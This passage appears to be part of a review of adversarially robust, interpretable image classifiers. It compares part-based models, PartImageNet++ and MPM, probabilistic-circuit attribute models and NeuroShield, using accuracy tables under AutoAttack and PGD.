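Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the step that blocks gradients by replacing the rules with a tiny neural network. Their first stage also segments the picture into parts, but the second stage receives only a summary of the segmentation. Depending on the version, this summary is either a 4 by 4 grid for each part or five numbers per part: a presence score, two coordinates for the centre, and the spread in height and width. Gradients can pass through both stages, so designers can train them together and attackers can target the whole system directly.

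The researchers used PartImageNet pictures, grouped into 11 broad classes such as birds and fish; Cityscapes, where the models had to distinguish people from vehicles; and PASCAL-Part, which had five classes. The table compares the five-number version with an ordinary ResNet-50, again giving accuracy on unaltered pictures first and under AutoAttack second. All the models had adversarial training, and the limit was 8 steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with a setting that balances the two accuracies.

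| Pictures | Training | ResNet-50 | Part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | Basic | 74.7% / 37.7% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| Cityscapes | Basic | 79.5% / 68.4% | 94.2% / 69.9% |
| PASCAL-Part | Basic | 47.1% / 37.8% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| PartImageNet | TRADES | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7% / 52.5% | 97.1% / 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2% / 12.6% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

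With basic adversarial training, the part model does much better than the model without parts on unaltered pictures but hardly better under attack. For TRADES, Sitawarin and colleagues chose models with similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the part model was more accurate under attack. The part model thus offers a better compromise between the two accuracies. It still needs adversarial training, because without it both kinds of model had 0.0% accuracy under attack on PartImageNet.

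Naming the parts may also matter less than it seems. When the five-number model was trained without part labels, its accuracy on unaltered PartImageNet pictures fell from 86.5% to 78.1%, but its accuracy under attack was 39.9%, slightly higher than with labels. The grid version did nearly as well with outlines of whole objects (83.5% on unaltered pictures and 39.2% under attack) as with outlines of parts (85.6% and 39.4%).

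These results are less likely than ROCK's to depend on blocked gradients. Raising the limit to 32 steps brought accuracy on all three datasets below 2%, as it should if the attack works. On PartImageNet, RayS left the grid version's accuracy at 71.0%, while simple gradient steps reduced it to about 45%. Some attacks that targeted the segmentation first and then the class were slightly stronger than the simple gradient steps, but none beat AutoAttack.

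They also tested the displayed parts by attacking the segmentation of the grid version. Without adversarial training, only 9.6% of the segmentation stayed correct, while the predicted class was still correct in 34.9% of the pictures. With adversarial training, the figures were 62.6% and 60.9%. Adversarial training therefore protects the displayed parts too, although more than a third of the segmentation was still wrong.

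Attacks that did change the class were more misleading. They usually left the outlines of the parts intact but changed which animal the parts were labelled as belonging to. A bird's head, body and tail might be labelled as a fish's, each in the right place. A reader would see a complete and consistent set of parts for the wrong class, and a defence that looks for disagreement between the parts might find none.

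### Part labels for all of ImageNet

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* makes a second criticism, that both designs had been tested only on small collections that suit them. Most of the pictures showed animals or vehicles, which divide easily into parts, and Sitawarin and colleagues used at most 11 broad classes. The 2026 team therefore outlined parts in 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reusing existing outlines for 90 of the classes. The work took 50 people about 8,000 hours and produced 406,364 outlines. For a few things that hardly divide into parts, such as flatworms, the whole object counts as one part.

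The team trained another network on these outlines and used it to label the parts in the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. It then built MPM, an ordinary classifier with small extra layers that predict the parts during training. These layers encourage the network to form features that reflect parts, and the team removes them after training.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet after adversarial training, with AutoAttack limited to 4 or 8 steps.

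| Classifier | Parameters in use | Unaltered | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without parts | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

MPM gains one percentage point under both attacks, far less than the 10 to 17 points that the two-stage models gained with TRADES on small collections. The two-stage model gains about half a point and needs more than twice as many parameters. A version of MPM trained only with human outlines was 9.4% accurate at 8 steps, worse than the network without parts, so MPM's gain depends on the automatic labels.

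On the 125 classes used for ROCK, MPM was 70.0% accurate on unaltered pictures and 18.9% at 8 steps, compared with 54.5% and 17.3% for ROCK. Li and colleagues caution that the training data differ, so these figures don't show which design is better.

MPM displays no parts, so testing it can't settle the question about displayed parts. A designer could keep the extra layers and display their output, but the predicted class doesn't depend on those layers. The displayed parts would be a second prediction made from some of the same features, and an attacker might change either prediction without changing the other.

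### Predicting attributes first

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied a concept bottleneck model that gives probabilities for attributes such as colour and shape. A second component, the probabilistic circuit, has learned how likely each class is for each combination of attributes. The system combines the two:

P(class) = sum over all combinations of P(combination in this picture) × P(class given that combination)

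Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the probabilities of the combinations. The second stage therefore adds no weakness of its own, but the class can still be wrong if the attributes are wrong.

Their improved version, RNPC, can tolerate some wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and an attack changes the predicted colour from red to blue. If no sign on the list is blue and round with a slash, RNPC counts this combination towards the nearest match, the no-entry sign. If every pair of classes differs in at least d attributes, RNPC can assign a combination to the right class despite up to (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down.

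In one test, each picture showed five handwritten digits and the class was their sum. Chen and Zhao chose the combinations so that any two with different sums differed in all five digits, which let RNPC tolerate two wrong digits. They attacked one digit at a time, changing each pixel by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 28/255). Accuracy on the attacked digit fell to nearly zero. The original system's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%.

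RNPC can still predict the right class when an attack makes it display a wrong attribute. For example, if a picture shows five 2s and the attack changes the first displayed digit to a 7, RNPC can still give the right answer, 10, while displaying digits that add up to 15. A reader could notice this contradiction, but a similar one would be harder to notice with a bird or a face.

The 80% figure is not a worst case, because the attacks in these tests aim to make the attributes wrong in whatever way is easiest. An adaptive attacker who wanted to change the class could instead push several digits towards a combination that gives a particular wrong sum.

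RNPC also needs classes that differ in many attributes. In the full collection of German traffic signs, some classes differ in only one, so RNPC can't tolerate any errors. It couldn't tolerate any for the two birds in the PEEB example either, because their descriptions differ only in the throat and the wings. Chen and Zhao mention that repeating an attribute would increase the number of differences, but if the copies came from the same prediction, one successful attack would change them all.

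Attributes can also fail together. On a selection of traffic signs that differed in at least three attributes, attacking any one attribute made the others much less accurate, and RNPC lost its advantage. Chen and Zhao suspect that the system had learned to recognise "white" partly from the diamond shape, because every diamond in the collection was white. A separate small network predicted each attribute, but this didn't prevent shared mistakes because each network took the whole picture as input.

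Adversarial training against one randomly chosen attribute at a time reduced this effect. Another test used computer-generated faces with eight attributes, such as hair colour. Both the original system and RNPC kept a high class accuracy when one attribute was attacked.

### Rules used only in training

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026), another system for traffic signs, uses rules to train the network rather than to choose the class. The network predicts the sign and attributes such as its shape, colour and icon. Training penalises the network if it confidently predicts a stop sign but gives "red" or "octagon" a low probability. The table shows the class accuracy on unaltered pictures and under PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, with a limit of 8.

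| Training | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 19.9% |
| One-step adversarial training | 96.5% | 35.0% |
| One-step adversarial training and rules | 98.2% | 42.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 4.5% | 38.7% |
| PGD adversarial training and rules | 98.5% | 56.0% |

The rules alone made the network easier to attack. The largest gain from adding them to adversarial training is 17 points, but the network without rules in that comparison identified only 4.5% of unaltered signs. It did better on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones, so it probably hadn't trained properly. The comparison with one-step adversarial training gives a more believable gain of 7.7 points. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues tested only PGD and a one-step attack, so AutoAttack might find more weaknesses.

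NeuroShield doesn't report how accurate the attributes were under attack. Its model computes the class and the attributes from the same 512 numbers, but it doesn't compute the class from the attributes. An attack could therefore change the predicted class from stop sign to speed limit while the display still showed "red" and "octagon". That contradiction could serve as an alarm, unless the attacker also changed the attributes to match.
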